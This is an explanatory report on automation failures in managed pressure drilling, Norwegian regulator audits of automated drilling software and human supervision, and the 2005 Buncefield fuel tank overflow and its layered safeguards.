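The change from the first row to the second is the main reason for putting software in charge of the valve. Every time the crew adds a stand, the friction pressure fades as the pumps slow, and the valve has to replace it at the same pace. *Influx while drilling with a Managed Pressure Drilling Unit in use*, from the Norwegian industry association Offshore Norge, describes the usual arrangement. A hydraulic model calculates in real time the valve pressure needed to produce the desired pressure at a chosen depth, and the valve adjusts to that set point. Accurate meters compare the mud going in with the mud coming out, so the crew can notice an influx early.

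A pressure change travels through mud at very roughly 1,200 metres per second, so it takes two or three seconds to get from the valve to the bottom of the hypothetical well. Software that ignores this delay can correct the same error twice and overshoot. *Demonstration of Automated Pressure Control System for Assisted Well Control Offshore Norway* describes a control system, tried out on a test rig, that calculates the delay and allows for it.

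A valve is also an imperfect substitute for heavier mud because it adds the same pressure at every depth. A valve that adds 20 bar at the bottom of the well also adds 20 bar halfway down, where heavier mud would add only 10. The added pressure can crack a weak layer high in the well even when the bottom would tolerate it.

### The failure on Mærsk Gallant

Ottermo and colleagues describe the incident in one sentence, as an example of the errors they wanted to study. They report that a sensor failed, the automatically controlled MPD valve opened too far, and the pressure in the well dropped excessively until the drilling team understood the situation. They do not give the date, the well or the pressures. No public investigation report seems to exist, so the only public account is SINTEF's summary, and it is unclear whether fluid entered the well.

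Two audits by the regulator, whose Norwegian name was then Petroleumstilsynet, give some idea of the rig's work with MPD, although neither deals with the incident. The first covered high-pressure exploration wells for Statoil. According to Petroleumstilsynet's *Rapport etter tilsyn med Statoil og Maersk Drilling Norge vedrørende HPHT boreoperasjoner* (2015), people on board were unsure which critical equipment would still work if the main power failed, including whether they could lift the drill string. The second covered a Total well with a planned length of 6,200 metres. Petroleumstilsynet's *Revisjonsrapport etter tilsyn med Total E&P Norge* (2016) records no breaches, and the drilling crew had done three days of simulator training beforehand. But some new equipment in one room had no identification number, and even tagged items were hard to find in the maintenance database. The auditors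 listed this under the traceability of pressure gauges and valves. If technicians can't find a gauge in the database, they may not test it on time and could miss a fault.

*Well Control Event in Exploration Drilling using MPD* (Napier-Sewell, 2020) reproduces an International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP) alert about a better-documented incident that unfolded in almost the same way. The crew was pulling the string out of an exploration well while the MPD system held the bottom pressure constant. The only sensor that measured the pressure at the valve failed. The software opened the valve completely, the well pressure fell below that of the rock, and 800 litres of fluid flowed in. The driller stopped the influx by closing the upper annular preventer. The crew then repaired the system, ran the string back to the bottom and continued. IOGP did not identify the rig, and nothing in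 the two accounts proves that they describe the same event.

The mechanism is probably the same as with a drifting pressure sensor on a vessel, except that the valve opens instead of closing. If the target pressure at the valve in the invented well is 20 bar and the gauge sticks at 30, the software keeps opening the valve until it is fully open. A gauge stuck below 20 bar would make the software close the valve, which could raise the pressure enough to crack the rock.

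### Where the chain could have been cut

Redundancy is cheapest to add at the sensor. After the 2020 incident, IOGP recommended using at least three pressure sensors with voting between them, so that the software can reject a reading that disagrees with the others. With readings of 20, 21 and 30 bar, it would discard the 30. IOGP also told managed pressure drilling (MPD) operators to check that this function was switched on, which suggests that a spare sensor can sit unused. Three sensors on the same short length of pipe can still fail together, since one plug of rock cuttings can block them all.

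Software can also check a pressure reading against the choke valve's movement, without a second gauge. While the pumps run steadily, opening the choke must lower the pressure upstream of it, so if the valve has opened noticeably and the reading has not changed, the reading is almost certainly wrong. According to Napier-Sewell (2021), IOGP advised companies after another incident to find out whether their MPD software had any logic for evaluating the raw data it received.

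How much harm an open valve can do depends on the choice of mud. In the well that Offshore Norge describes, the mud column alone was designed to hold back the fluid in the rock, and the valve pressure was meant to keep the walls of the hole from collapsing. In the invented well, mud of 1,570 kilograms per cubic metre would give 462 bar on its own, so a fully open valve would not let fluid in. But friction would raise this to 477 bar during drilling. If the rock cracked at 480 bar, the margins would be 2 bar against inflow and 3 bar against cracking, and the effect of a one per cent error in the density would exceed either. Planners use lighter mud and valve pressure because the window is narrow, so a failure of MPD can matter most in the wells that most need it.

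The position a valve takes when its control fails also matters. Napier-Sewell (2026), in *Lessons Learned*, reproduces an IOGP alert with unusually complete figures. The mud was 1.69 times as dense as water, and the crew wanted the pressure at the bottom of the well to equal that of mud with a relative density of 1.96. The forecast pressure of the fluid in the rock was equivalent to 1.89, so the mud alone was much too light. The figures imply a vertical depth of about 4,080 metres and a need for at least 80 bar at the valve once the pumps stopped.

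The crew was slowing the pumps when the electrical control of the chokes developed a fault. The valve pressure fell to 56 bar, about 24 bar too low. The driller closed the annular preventer, and the crew later pumped the pressure back up to about 108 bar. Technicians found two completely loose fuses. The well had been underbalanced for six or seven minutes, but no fluid flowed in because no permeable rock was exposed.

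The company had asked for chokes that hold their position when something fails, but the investigation concluded that they were set to open. The alert is somewhat unclear on this point, because one passage describes an interlock holding a choke in place and another describes the chokes opening. Holding position would not have been enough anyway, because mud drains through a partly open choke as the pumps slow, and the pressure falls. No single fail position suits all pump conditions. Holding is safe while the pumps run at a constant rate, but the choke has to close when they slow down, and closing it while they run at full rate can raise the pressure enough to crack the rock.

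The crew is the last safeguard before the blowout preventer. Crews reacted quickly in both the 2020 and the 2026 alerts, but a quick reaction can't be counted on. Maersk Training's *Learning from real incidents* describes an influx during MPD on a client's platform, which investigators thought the crew could have stopped earlier. The client programmed the same events into Maersk Training's simulator, with essentially the same procedures, and five of six crews also closed the well too late. Maersk Training sells such courses, but the result is still persuasive, because a mistake that five of six crews repeat probably comes from the procedures and the system. In another case, a "sluggish" and badly calibrated automatic choke let the pressure drop below the set point while the pumps were off. TapRooT's *Well Control Event When Using an MPD System* concludes that a driller who detects an influx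 should close the well immediately, with or without MPD. That may be hard in practice, because the system usually corrects the pressure by itself, which gives the driller a reason to wait.

### The three protective functions

Drilling and Wells Interoperability Standards (D-WIS) is an industry group that develops a common interface for drilling software. Its *Drilling Process Protection* sets out three functions for protecting the well. The group leaves the protection of the machines to others.

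The safe operating envelope is a set of limits on commands. Before a command reaches a machine, the rig's central software checks it against what the drilling process and the machine can tolerate. The same limits apply whether the command comes from a person or a program. In the invented well, engineers might require at least 465 bar at the bottom, which means the valve must supply at least 9 bar during drilling. The central software would then refuse any command to open the valve far enough to bring its pressure below 9 bar.

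A software limit on valve commands would have helped on Mærsk Gallant only if it did not depend on the failed sensor. A gauge stuck at 30 bar would make every command look safe. The software would have to estimate the pressure from the valve's position and the flow through it. At half the flow, the same opening gives only about a quarter of the pressure, so the maximum allowed opening also has to shrink as the pumps slow.

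The envelope is also only as accurate as the numbers people type in. Entering a density of 1,520 instead of 1,500 raises the calculated bottom pressure by 6 bar, more than the 5 bar margin built into the limit. Companies told Ottermo and colleagues that people rarely or never report errors such as mistyped values and confusion over units, decimal points and thousand separators.

Fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) handles faults already under way. It monitors the process continuously, even when a person is at the controls. When it detects something abnormal, it immediately acts to keep the well as safe as possible. It then identifies and isolates the cause and recovers so that the original command can resume. On Mærsk Gallant, FDIR could have detected that the valve was opening without any change in the sensor reading, stopped the valve, excluded the sensor, switched to another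 one and returned to the target pressure. With a working spare sensor, this might have taken seconds.

Identifying the cause is the difficult step. The crew in the Offshore Norge case had lost mud into a weak layer, at one point at more than 220 barrels an hour. Some of it later flowed back, as mud does when cracks in the rock close again. Drillers call this ballooning, and at the surface it looks much like an influx. When the well began to gain fluid at about 30 barrels an hour, the crew closed it after a gain of more than five barrels (about 800 litres). The drill string was already stuck, and they had to cut it and plug the hole. The cause matters because more valve pressure stops an influx but pushes more mud into the cracks if the well is ballooning. An FDIR program that relies on the same flow meters would have the same difficulty telling the two apart.

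Safe Mode Management (SMM) takes over when an automated function fails, the central software loses contact with a supplier's program, or isolation or recovery fails. It puts the machines in a state that is safe for the current operation and holds them there for at least a few tens of seconds, so that a driller who may not have been following closely has time to regain control. Rodica Mihai, a senior researcher at the Norwegian institute NORCE, told Havtil that the aim is to avoid both an abrupt shutdown and leaving everything to the operator.

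For a failure like the one on Mærsk Gallant during drilling, the safe mode would probably hold the valve at its last trustworthy position, keep the pumps steady and stop any hoisting, because lifting the string lowers the pressure further. During tripping, with the pumps off, the valve would have to close instead.

The D-WIS minimum of a few tens of seconds for the safe mode is short. The crew of Deepsea Bollsta took about 45 seconds to give the command to close the blowout preventer, so a safe mode that expired after 30 seconds would have ended too early for them. Engineers could let the safe mode last until the driller confirms that he or she has taken over, but not indefinitely, because a drill string that stands still for long can get stuck.

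SMM also requires equipment that responds to commands. If fuses in the choke control system are loose, as in the 2026 alert, software may be unable to move the chokes at all. The driller then depends on the blowout preventer, which needs its own power and controls.

### Automated rigs in 2025 and 2026

In interviews from 2021 or earlier, Ottermo and colleagues found automated drilling systems on only a few rigs, with more on the way. By 2026 Havtil described artificial intelligence and autonomous functions as increasingly important in drilling. It reported work from NORCE that examines three hypothetical cases: a system that drills on uncertain data while the driller cannot see enough to step in, an AI-based MPD system that a person only supervises, and a language model that makes mistakes in a drilling plan. These cases help designers find weak points but don't show how often such problems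 occur.

It is hard to judge automation itself from the measured results. JPT's *Study highlights link between pore pressure uncertainty and well control incidents* reports that Norway had 15 well-control incidents in 2025, which caused 35 days of lost time, but the total is not split between wells drilled with and without managed pressure drilling (MPD). Between October 2023 and July 2024, IOGP issued ten lessons from well-control incidents, and three have MPD in the title, including one about a crew operating the choke wrongly. IOGP picks its cases for teaching, and companies tend to use MPD in difficult wells, so this share does not measure the method's risk. A fair comparison would need the number of wells drilled with each method and an adjustment for how difficult the wells were.

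There is still a reasonable case for automation. A valve that adjusts automatically with the pumps can hold a pressure that a person would struggle to maintain by hand, and Ottermo and colleagues point out that conventional drilling close to the pressure limits can often be the more dangerous choice. However, managed pressure drilling uses new equipment that crews may not know well. IWCF's *IOGP Well Control Incident Lesson Sharing* discusses a 2021 case in which poor communication and a weak grasp of new technology led to a large influx before the crew closed the well.

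Much of this equipment comes from different suppliers, and the connections between their systems can cause faults. In the incident behind the advice on raw data, the MPD pipework joined the rig's return line downstream of the rig's own flow detector and the mud-logging equipment. The returning mud bypassed both, so the crew lost an independent way of noticing an influx. Working methods can conflict too. Drill pipe with a built-in cable requires people on the drill floor, while automated drilling control requires the floor to be empty, so a crew that uses both has to do a special risk assessment. People also forget to switch automated functions back on after maintenance, and others on the rig then rely on protection that is not running.

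The machines also share a power supply. Companies told Ottermo and colleagues that during tripping the drawworks could demand more power than the rest of the system could handle, enough to black out the rig. Engineers added a filter that limits how fast the load can change. Without it, a hoisting program could have stopped the mud pumps and disabled the choke at the same time. In the hypothetical well, if the choke was set to open when it lost power, the well pressure would fall to 19 bar below the pressure in the rock, as the last row of the table shows.

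Disagreement between models is harder to eliminate through engineering. Interviewees in the SINTEF study had seen simulations from different suppliers that did not match, and Mihai expects more of this as systems interact, since programs built on different data can produce different results for the same situation. If one supplier's model puts the friction in the hypothetical well at 15 bar and another's puts it at 25, they will calculate bottom pressures of 476 and 486 bar. If the rock cracks at 480, the second program will indicate that the valve should open and the first will not. Always following the higher estimate brings the well closer to an influx, while always following the lower one brings it closer to cracking the rock.

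Comparing the two results would easily detect the conflict, but deciding what the valve should do until a person resolves it is harder. While the pumps run steadily, holding the valve still and calling the driller seems best. D-WIS's triggers for a safe mode are a failed function, a lost connection, and an unsuccessful isolation or recovery. Two programs that work normally but disagree do not clearly meet any of them.

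## Norwegian audits of people supervising automated drilling

Most safeguards in automated drilling depend on a person who has followed what the software was doing and can carry on without it. A safe mode, for example, holds a well steady only until the driller takes over. In October 2021 and March 2022, the Norwegian regulator, now called Havtil, sent auditors to two rigs working for Equinor to check whether drillers could take over in this way.

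### What the auditors found

The Petroleum Safety Authority Norway audited two rigs that used automated drilling control, a set of programs that run the machines, calculate conditions in the well and advise the driller. *Report of an audit of technology development* (2021) covers Transocean Enabler, which was drilling on the Johan Castberg field in the Barents Sea. *Report after audit of Equinor and KCA Deutag Askepott Oseberg South* (2022) covers Askepott, which the contractor KCA Deutag ran on the Oseberg field in the North Sea. The auditors held 13 interviews for the first audit and 14 for the second, watched demonstrations and sampled the companies' management systems.

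The audits found six non-conformities on Transocean Enabler and seven on Askepott. Equinor was responsible for one on each rig and the drilling contractor for the rest.

| | Transocean Enabler, 2021 | Askepott, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Equinor's breach | Did not check how Transocean handled the risks of automated drilling | Put software into use without qualifying it |
| Training | No system-specific requirements for temporary staff | Courses ran before the software was finished |
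| Alarms | No proof of any alarm analysis | More standing alarms than the company's own limit |
| Screens | No analysis to show that the design reduced errors | Same information looked different in two systems |
| Procedures | Nothing on the program that detects influxes | Mostly set-up checklists, nothing on monitoring |
| Time in the driller's chair | Three to six hours, sometimes a whole shift | No guidance on how long |

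Both rigs had breaches in alarms, instructions and training, the areas where HSE wants exceptional care before it accepts that an operator will fail less than 1 time in 10. On these rigs, even a failure rate of 1 in 10 seems optimistic. In the hypothetical pressure surge calculation, an operator who failed half the time instead of 1 time in 10 would raise the accident rate from one in 10,000 years to one in 2,000 years.

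The main program on Askepott was NOV's Novos, which ties the automated functions together. It ran alongside the rig's older control system, Cyberbase. Each system had its own alarms, and the driller had to enter related values in both to set up an operation. Programs from other suppliers could run inside Novos but had no access to its alarm system. If one of them detected a fault, somebody in an operation centre on land had to phone the driller. On Deepsea Bollsta, the crew could hardly hear the radio over the alarms, and the same noise would have made a phone call harder to hear.

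KCA Deutag had known about problems with the screens since 2019, when the classification society DNV criticised them in a design review. The company registered a non-conformity but soon closed it without doing anything, relying on the supplier's promise of future upgrades and on a NOV analysis it could not read. The upgrades made before the audit were mostly small changes to the graphics.

Crews on Askepott switched to manual control whenever they doubted the software or it was too slow to meet their performance targets. On Transocean Enabler, some interviewees said the threshold for taking manual control was high. People on both rigs knew little about the risks of changing modes. KCA Deutag had planned a measure to address this but cancelled it, along with a human factors analysis.

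Suppose the driller in the invented well takes over just as the pumps stop and keeps the valve pressure at 20 bar, which was right for drilling. The friction disappears, and the pressure at the bottom falls to 461 bar, only 1 bar above that of the fluid in the rock. The software would have raised the valve pressure to 35 bar. Drillers have to know which adjustments the software was making, because those adjustments stop when they take over.

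Software changes add to the problem. Transocean Enabler had gone through about 300 updates and fixes since installation. The auditors list tests going back to 2017, so the programs may have changed about every five days on average. Transocean mostly assessed the risk within each change itself and could not show how it had handled the effect on drilling. On Askepott, crews passed new instructions to the next shift without updating the written procedures.

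Automated drilling also makes work easy to time. The auditors on Transocean Enabler saw 28 indicators that measured single operations in minutes and seconds. Crew members and supervisors there said the time pressure affected safe work. In the slide set *HF and digitalization*, Bergh (2022), a member of both audit teams, asks whether such indicators mislead. The slides also raise concerns about technology that suits its operators badly, product development during full operation, change that outpaces work routines, and information lost between sites. Bergh wrote about the subject again in a 2024 article in *Ergonomics* with two fellow auditors, Teigen and Dørum. In *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, Johnsen and Park (2025) cite Bergh's 2024 work for the view that the industry neglects human factors in both development projects and operations.

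### Equinor and the unqualified software

Norwegian rules require a company to qualify new technology by setting criteria for the conditions in which people will use it and showing that it meets them. Equinor included the Novos software in contracts with drilling companies from 2018, before qualifying it. Equinor first treated the software as an upgrade, and started a qualification two months after signing the purchase contract. It planned to evaluate Novos on the first three mobile rigs before installing it more widely. Nobody carried out those evaluations, and Novos went into use on at least eight facilities. Testing mostly covered whether the software worked and connected properly. When asked about criteria for the people using it, Equinor could say only that users had taken part.

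Equinor responded to the Transocean Enabler audit by saying it had taken measures to follow up the same conditions with every rig owner under contract. It was still carrying them out when the auditors reached Askepott. The Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Equinor/KCA Deutag* (2022) sets out the order that followed. Equinor had until 1 October 2022 to introduce interim measures to keep drilling with Novos safe, and until 1 May 2023 to draw up proper criteria and show that Novos met the rules. KCA Deutag had to explain by 1 October 2022 how it would handle its own breaches.

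The regulator met Equinor three times in 2023 and repeatedly asked it to clarify its criteria. In September 2025 Equinor confirmed that Novos was running on several mobile rigs and would be installed on more. It had chosen to keep the software at technology readiness level 4, "ready for first use", so its qualification had not advanced since the audit. Havtil's *Order to Equinor* (2025) calls the use on additional rigs a serious breach. The new order, dated 19 December 2025, requires Equinor to show that Novos can meet the rules before any further facility starts using it, and sets a deadline of 1 June 2026. It does not require rigs that already have Novos to stop using it.

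The missing qualification means that Novos had been used on working rigs for more than three years without the evidence that the rules require before first use. It doesn't prove that Novos is dangerous, and neither audit report describes an accident caused by the software.

### Why watching is harder than drilling

A driller who works the controls learns about the well from how the drill string responds to each movement, while a supervisor has to look for the same information. Drillers on Askepott said that the software, which was supposed to improve their overview, distanced them from what was happening at the bottom of the well. Some said they had lost their "feel" or found it hard to "remember" the well.

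*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes the out-of-the-loop problem as a decline in the operator's attention when working with highly automated systems. Making the software more reliable tends to make the problem worse. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, take this point from the psychologist Mica Endsley, who calls it the automation conundrum. Software that fails once a year doesn't keep a driller alert and in practice the way hourly failures would.

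Automation also leaves people with a poor mix of tasks. Drilling Contractor (2024) lists small adjustments that are not worth automating and events too complex, rare or irregular to automate. A driller may therefore sit for hours with little to do and then have to handle an unusually difficult event.

Drilling crews can trust automation too little or too much. *Challenges and Opportunities of Implementing the Operators' Perspective* (Holen, Aalberg and Johnsen, 2023) draws on interviews with 27 people involved in two drilling automation projects. Some described crews switching off systems that could have done the job, because they did not understand what the software was calculating. The paper also cites an earlier study in which a drilling crew underestimated the risk because they were overconfident in new technology. Some systems switched themselves off when they reached their operating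 limits, which left the driller to decide what to do despite having a poor grasp of the situation.

Saghafian and colleagues cite research on automated cars that found people need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before they take over. Johnsen and Park write that in critical situations people can need up to ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly, though this is an observation and not a measured average.

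Neither number comes from an experiment on drillers. Drivers return to a familiar task and can see the road, while a driller has to infer what is happening several kilometres away, so 27 seconds is probably too short for a drilling emergency. But a well often gives more warning than a road. In the Offshore Norge case, the well gained about 30 barrels an hour. At that rate, a 27-second delay would let in about 36 litres, and a ten-minute delay would let in five barrels, roughly the gain at which that crew closed the well. At ten times the rate, a ten-minute delay would let in 50 barrels. The crew on Deepsea Bollsta did not have that much time. Taking 27 seconds to recover and 26 for the preventer to close would have given the gas nearly a minute to rise, even if the crew had understood the situation at once.

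There is less evidence from drilling itself. Holen and colleagues cite a simulator study that found a correlation between the degree of automation and the risk of errors, but they give no figures. The closest figure comes from the Maersk Training exercise, in which five of six crews closed the well too late. However, six crews is a small sample, and no group drilled by hand for comparison.

Companies usually respond with training, but the suppliers and drillers that Holen and colleagues interviewed disagreed about its value. Some suppliers said nobody would need it once robots arrived. Drillers wanted simulator sessions on what happens near a system's limits, and one supplier had built a full-scale test site where crews could practise taking over. Johnsen and Park use a ranking of safety measures that places training fourth of five, below removing the hazard, replacing the method and improving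 the equipment. By that ranking, more practice for drillers is useful but doesn't make up for a screen that hides the fault.

### What a supervisor would need to see

In a 2026 article summarised by Havtil, Mihai and colleagues at NORCE focus on the screen. They want each user to get the right information, not simply more, because too much makes the situation harder to understand. Drillers need to see what the system is doing and how uncertain it is, while people in more supervisory roles need to know its limitations. The three scenarios differ in who the user is and how much time there is to act.

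In the first scenario, the system drills on uncertain data. Suppose that in the invented well the signals from near the bit stop arriving and the software carries on with an estimate. A reading of 476 bar would look the same as before. If the screen showed "476 bar, plus or minus 20, last measured 12 minutes ago", the driller would know that the true pressure might already be below the 460 bar in the rock. The driller also needs to see the next planned action, such as pulling up the string, while there is still time to cancel it. KCA Deutag had not prepared for this on Askepott. Its risk review of the drill pipe with a built-in cable covered loss of communication, but not how a dropout would affect the people drilling.

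In the managed pressure drilling scenario, the supervisor could lose track because they cannot see what the AI system bases its decisions on. On Mærsk Gallant, a display showing only the faulty pressure reading could have made the opening valve look like a sensible correction. A supervisor needs to see the valve's position next to the pressure, the position that an independent model predicts at the current flow, and the difference between mud going in and mud coming out. A valve that is 70 percent open when the model predicts 35 percent is a clear warning, and an alarm on that gap would alert the supervisor even if nobody was looking at the display.

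In the last scenario, a planner uses a language model. There is time to check the plan, but an error in it can affect the safeguards that depend on it. Suppose the model takes a fluid pressure of 450 bar from a neighbouring well when the right figure is 460. Engineers who want a margin of 5 bar will set the lowest permitted pressure at 455 instead of 465. The safe operating envelope will then include pressures at which fluid flows into the well, and an alarm based on the same plan will not sound. The planner would need to see where each number came from, which ones the model produced without a source, and what a separate engineering program calculates. Even then, a reviewer might trust a clean-looking plan, as the staff on Deepsea Bollsta trusted the log.

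### Benefits, and failures that nobody counts

These findings do not show that manual drilling is safer. The auditors wrote that automated systems can reduce risk because they carry out operations more consistently and analyse more information faster. Havtil's *Automation and autonomous systems* adds that automation may help detect failures earlier. Robots on the drill floor keep people away from heavy moving pipe, but only if the crew is willing to use them. Holen and colleagues heard of a pipe-handling robot that went back to shore because its developers had involved the drillers too little and the crew refused to work with it.

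Equinor uses AI to monitor more than 700 rotating machines through 24,000 sensors, according to Offshore's *AI helping Equinor speed up seismic interpretation, well planning* (2026). That is far more than control room staff could follow by eye. Equinor says the monitoring has improved safety and reduced the risk of sudden shutdowns, but it gives no count of faults caught or missed. As long as the machines keep their ordinary trips, a missed warning means losing the chance to repair early, but the protection layers stay in place. This kind of monitoring is therefore much easier to make safe than software that controls a well.

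Few records exist for weighing these benefits against the failures. Ottermo and colleagues found no standard way to report incidents in automated drilling and no well-established company rules on which near misses to report. Their interviewees worried that more reporting would distract drillers from the well, so they wanted software to do most of it.

In 2025, principal engineer Elisabeth Lootz said in Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry* that nobody had developed criteria for reporting AI-related incidents. Companies had reported no such incidents to Havtil, and Havtil had seen no systematic reporting inside the companies and no investigation of an incident involving AI. Lootz also said that many companies rely on a person always being there to monitor the AI and step in, although research shows that people's ability to do so declines over time. Havtil had sent the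 industry a memorandum that May on how existing rules apply to AI. The scenarios in the 2026 NORCE article are hypothetical, perhaps partly because there were no recorded cases to use.

Under these conditions, a count of zero is weak evidence of safety. Norwegian rules require companies to notify the regulator of hazards and accidents, so a blowout that began with bad AI advice would be reported as a blowout. But cases in which the driller ignored the software's bad advice go unreported. Models can also become less accurate as conditions change, as Lootz warned, and a run of ignored advice could be the earliest sign of that.

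Some of the data would be easy to collect. Ottermo and colleagues describe a drilling recorder that logs measurements, commands, screens and alarms. It could mark every switch from automatic to manual control and save the data from the minutes before, without the driller writing anything. On Askepott, that would have shown how often crews switched from Novos to manual control. Asking the driller one question afterwards could separate the times when the software seemed wrong from the times when it was only slow.

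## Buncefield, 2005: a stuck gauge and a switch that did not work

The level gauge on Tank 912, a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in southern England, stuck 14 times in the three months or so before 11 December 2005. Nobody kept a proper count of failures at the depot, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge was sticking. On the night of the explosion, it stuck again while the tank was filling. A separate switch should then have stopped the flow, but it was out of action. The spilled petrol caused an explosion and a fire that burned for five days.

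The fullest official account of the causes is *Buncefield*, which the COMAH Competent Authority published in 2011, after the criminal trials. The Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations cover British sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances, and HSE and the Environment Agency jointly act as the Competent Authority.

### The night of the overflow

Three pipelines from refineries supplied Buncefield, and road tankers took most of the fuel away. Tank 912 could hold 6 million litres. It stood on a site owned by a joint venture of Total and Chevron and run by Total's staff. At 18:50 on Saturday 10 December, the tank began to receive unleaded petrol at about 550 cubic metres an hour.

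At 03:05 the reading on the control room screen stopped rising. The gauge controlled three alarms, set at successively higher levels, and none could sound because the reading stayed below all three. The supervisors relied on these alarms to control filling. When storage space was short, they sometimes let the level go past the high alarm, and occasionally past the highest one. The written procedures gave no guidance on when this was acceptable.

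The supervisors had little other information. The gauge system had a single screen on which the tanks' windows overlapped, and Tank 912's window was at or near the back. The supervisors did not control the pipeline filling the tank and could not see its flow rate. They also seem to have been confused about which pipeline was filling which tank, because another large batch of unleaded petrol was arriving at the same time. Shortly before the explosion the flow rose to about 900 cubic metres an hour, and nobody told them. Spare tank capacity that allows ten minutes to react at 550 cubic metres an hour allows only about six at 900.

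Stopping the flow would have been difficult even for a supervisor who had noticed the problem. The screen showed a red emergency stop button for the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. The alternatives were to telephone another terminal or use an emergency call point on the neighbouring company's site.

Official figures for the spill differ. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, the independent panel that supervised the investigation, calculated in 2006 that the tank was full at about 05:20. The Competent Authority states that petrol was spilling by 05:37 and that more than 250,000 litres escaped. The Process Safety Leadership Group, a body of regulators, companies and trade unions, put the spill at about 300 tonnes, or roughly 400,000 litres, in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009). Different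 start times probably explain the gap between the two volumes. At the recorded flow rates, the pipeline delivered about 410,000 litres between 05:20 and the explosion at 06:01, and about 250,000 litres between 05:37 and 06:01.

### A missing padlock

The separate switch hung near the top of the tank. When the floating lid on the petrol rose far enough to lift a weight, a magnet moved and triggered the switch, which was meant to sound an alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines. Technicians could test the switch by raising a lever on the outside, which had the same effect as a rising lid. Returning the lever to horizontal put the switch back into service.

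The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had designed the switch so customers could also use it to detect a low level. Technicians tested that version by lowering the lever, but on a high-level switch like the one on Tank 912, a lowered lever disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal.

Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch in July 2004, left the padlock off. Its staff seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and TAV had not explained its purpose. Without it, the lever was either down or free to fall after each test. A technician could confirm that the alarm circuit worked and then leave the switch unable to respond to a full tank. After the accident, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal, which is a better safeguard than the padlock because it works even if nobody on the site understands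 it.

The gauge and the switch were separate devices, but Motherwell maintained both. It treated each fault in the gauge as a separate repair and never investigated why the gauge kept sticking. Supervisors often freed the gauge themselves, by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and did not always record the fault. The site's managers did not check the contractor's work closely enough to notice either problem.

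Having both devices also made a fault in either one look less urgent. In early April 2004, staff knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 was broken, but they kept using the tank for almost three months until the new one arrived. Another busy petrol tank had no such switch for at least nine months. Later, one supervisor asked for a back-up switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable. The request made sense, but the same contractor might have left that switch without its padlock too.

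### Counting layers that share a gauge

The basic layer calculation goes wrong when layers share a part. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tank has an alarm the operator fails to respond to 1 time in 10, an automatic shutdown that fails 1 time in 10, and a separate switch that fails 1 time in 100. The alarm and the shutdown take their readings from the same gauge.

| Situation | Layers that count | Chance that a dangerous filling overflows |
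|---|---|---|
| All three assumed independent | Alarm, shutdown, switch | 1 in 10,000 |
| Shared gauge taken into account | Alarm or shutdown, switch | 1 in 1,000 |
| Stuck gauge starts the accident | Switch | 1 in 100 |
| Stuck gauge, switch out of order | None | Certain |

The top two rows apply when something other than the gauge starts the accident, such as an operator sending fuel to the wrong tank. Counting the alarm and shutdown as one layer slightly overstates the risk, because some of their failures are unrelated to the gauge. If the gauge caused half of each layer's failures, both would fail together about 5 times in 100, and the overall result would be about 1 in 1,900, still much closer to 1 in 1,000 than to 1 in 10,000.

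When a gauge failure starts the accident, the alarm and shutdown that depend on the gauge have already failed, so they cannot count as protection in the risk calculation. The Process Safety Leadership Group explicitly bars companies from counting an alarm that comes from the gauge whose failure they are considering. Similarly, if the accident begins because a valve fails to close, a layer of protection that needs the same valve does not count. People are harder to classify, but the group warns that an operator who forgot to stop the filling may not be someone the company can rely on to respond to the next alarm.

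How often the gauge stuck matters as much as the layers of protection behind it. It stuck fourteen times in just over three months, which is about 50 times a year. If staff missed 1 in 10 of these failures until the tank was full, the switch would be needed five times a year. A switch that fails 1 time in 100 would then let the tank overflow about every 20 years. Making Tank 912 safe would therefore have required finding out why the gauge kept sticking, as well as repairing the padlock.

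Other companies made similar mistakes in their risk calculations. After the explosion, HSE reviewed early layer of protection calculations for fuel tanks. The Process Safety Leadership Group's list of the faults HSE found includes optimistic figures for human error, counting the same operator as a safeguard more than once, and no allowance for a single cause disabling several layers.

### From one tank to more than twenty

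The petrol overflowed through vents in the roof of Tank 912. A metal plate and a stiffening ring on the tank broke the falling liquid into droplets, and its lighter components evaporated quickly. The evaporation chilled the damp air and formed an ice mist, which security cameras recorded as a white cloud. The vapour was heavier than air, so it filled the bund, the walled area around the tank, and then flowed over the wall. By 05:46 it was about 2 metres deep.

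With no wind to disperse it, the cloud spread to about 360 metres across. It covered parts of a nearby industrial estate and reached a tank of aviation fuel on the neighbouring company's site. Tanker drivers and passers-by noticed the cloud and alerted the staff. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which started the firewater pump, and the COMAH Competent Authority thinks a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion disabled the pumphouse and with it the depot's firefighting system.

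The investigation board estimated blast pressures of 700 to 1,000 millibars in nearby car parks, where a method then in use would have predicted 20 to 50. More than 40 people were injured but nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday. The incident damaged more than 2,000 homes and 600 businesses, according to HSE's *Buncefield 20 years on* (2025). The fires involved 23 large fuel tanks, according to HSE's *Buncefield Explosion Mechanism Phase 1 (Volumes 1 and 2)*.

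An accident usually spreads from one tank to the next in stages. Heat from a burning tank evaporates the fuel in a neighbouring tank and weakens its steel. Burning liquid runs under other tanks, and a blast can tear pipes and walls, which releases more fuel. Spacing the tanks apart slows the spread because heat and blast weaken with distance. Doubling the distance from a small fire reduces the heat to about a quarter.

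Spacing helped much less at Buncefield because the cloud had already spread among the tanks when it ignited. The Process Safety Leadership Group later told companies to assume that such an explosion kills everyone within 250 metres of the tank unless they are in a building designed to withstand it. Between 250 and 400 metres, it rates the likelihood of death as low. These distances are for protecting people, and a depot could hardly keep its tanks 250 metres apart. Stopping the flow of fuel early is much more useful than spacing against a cloud of this size.

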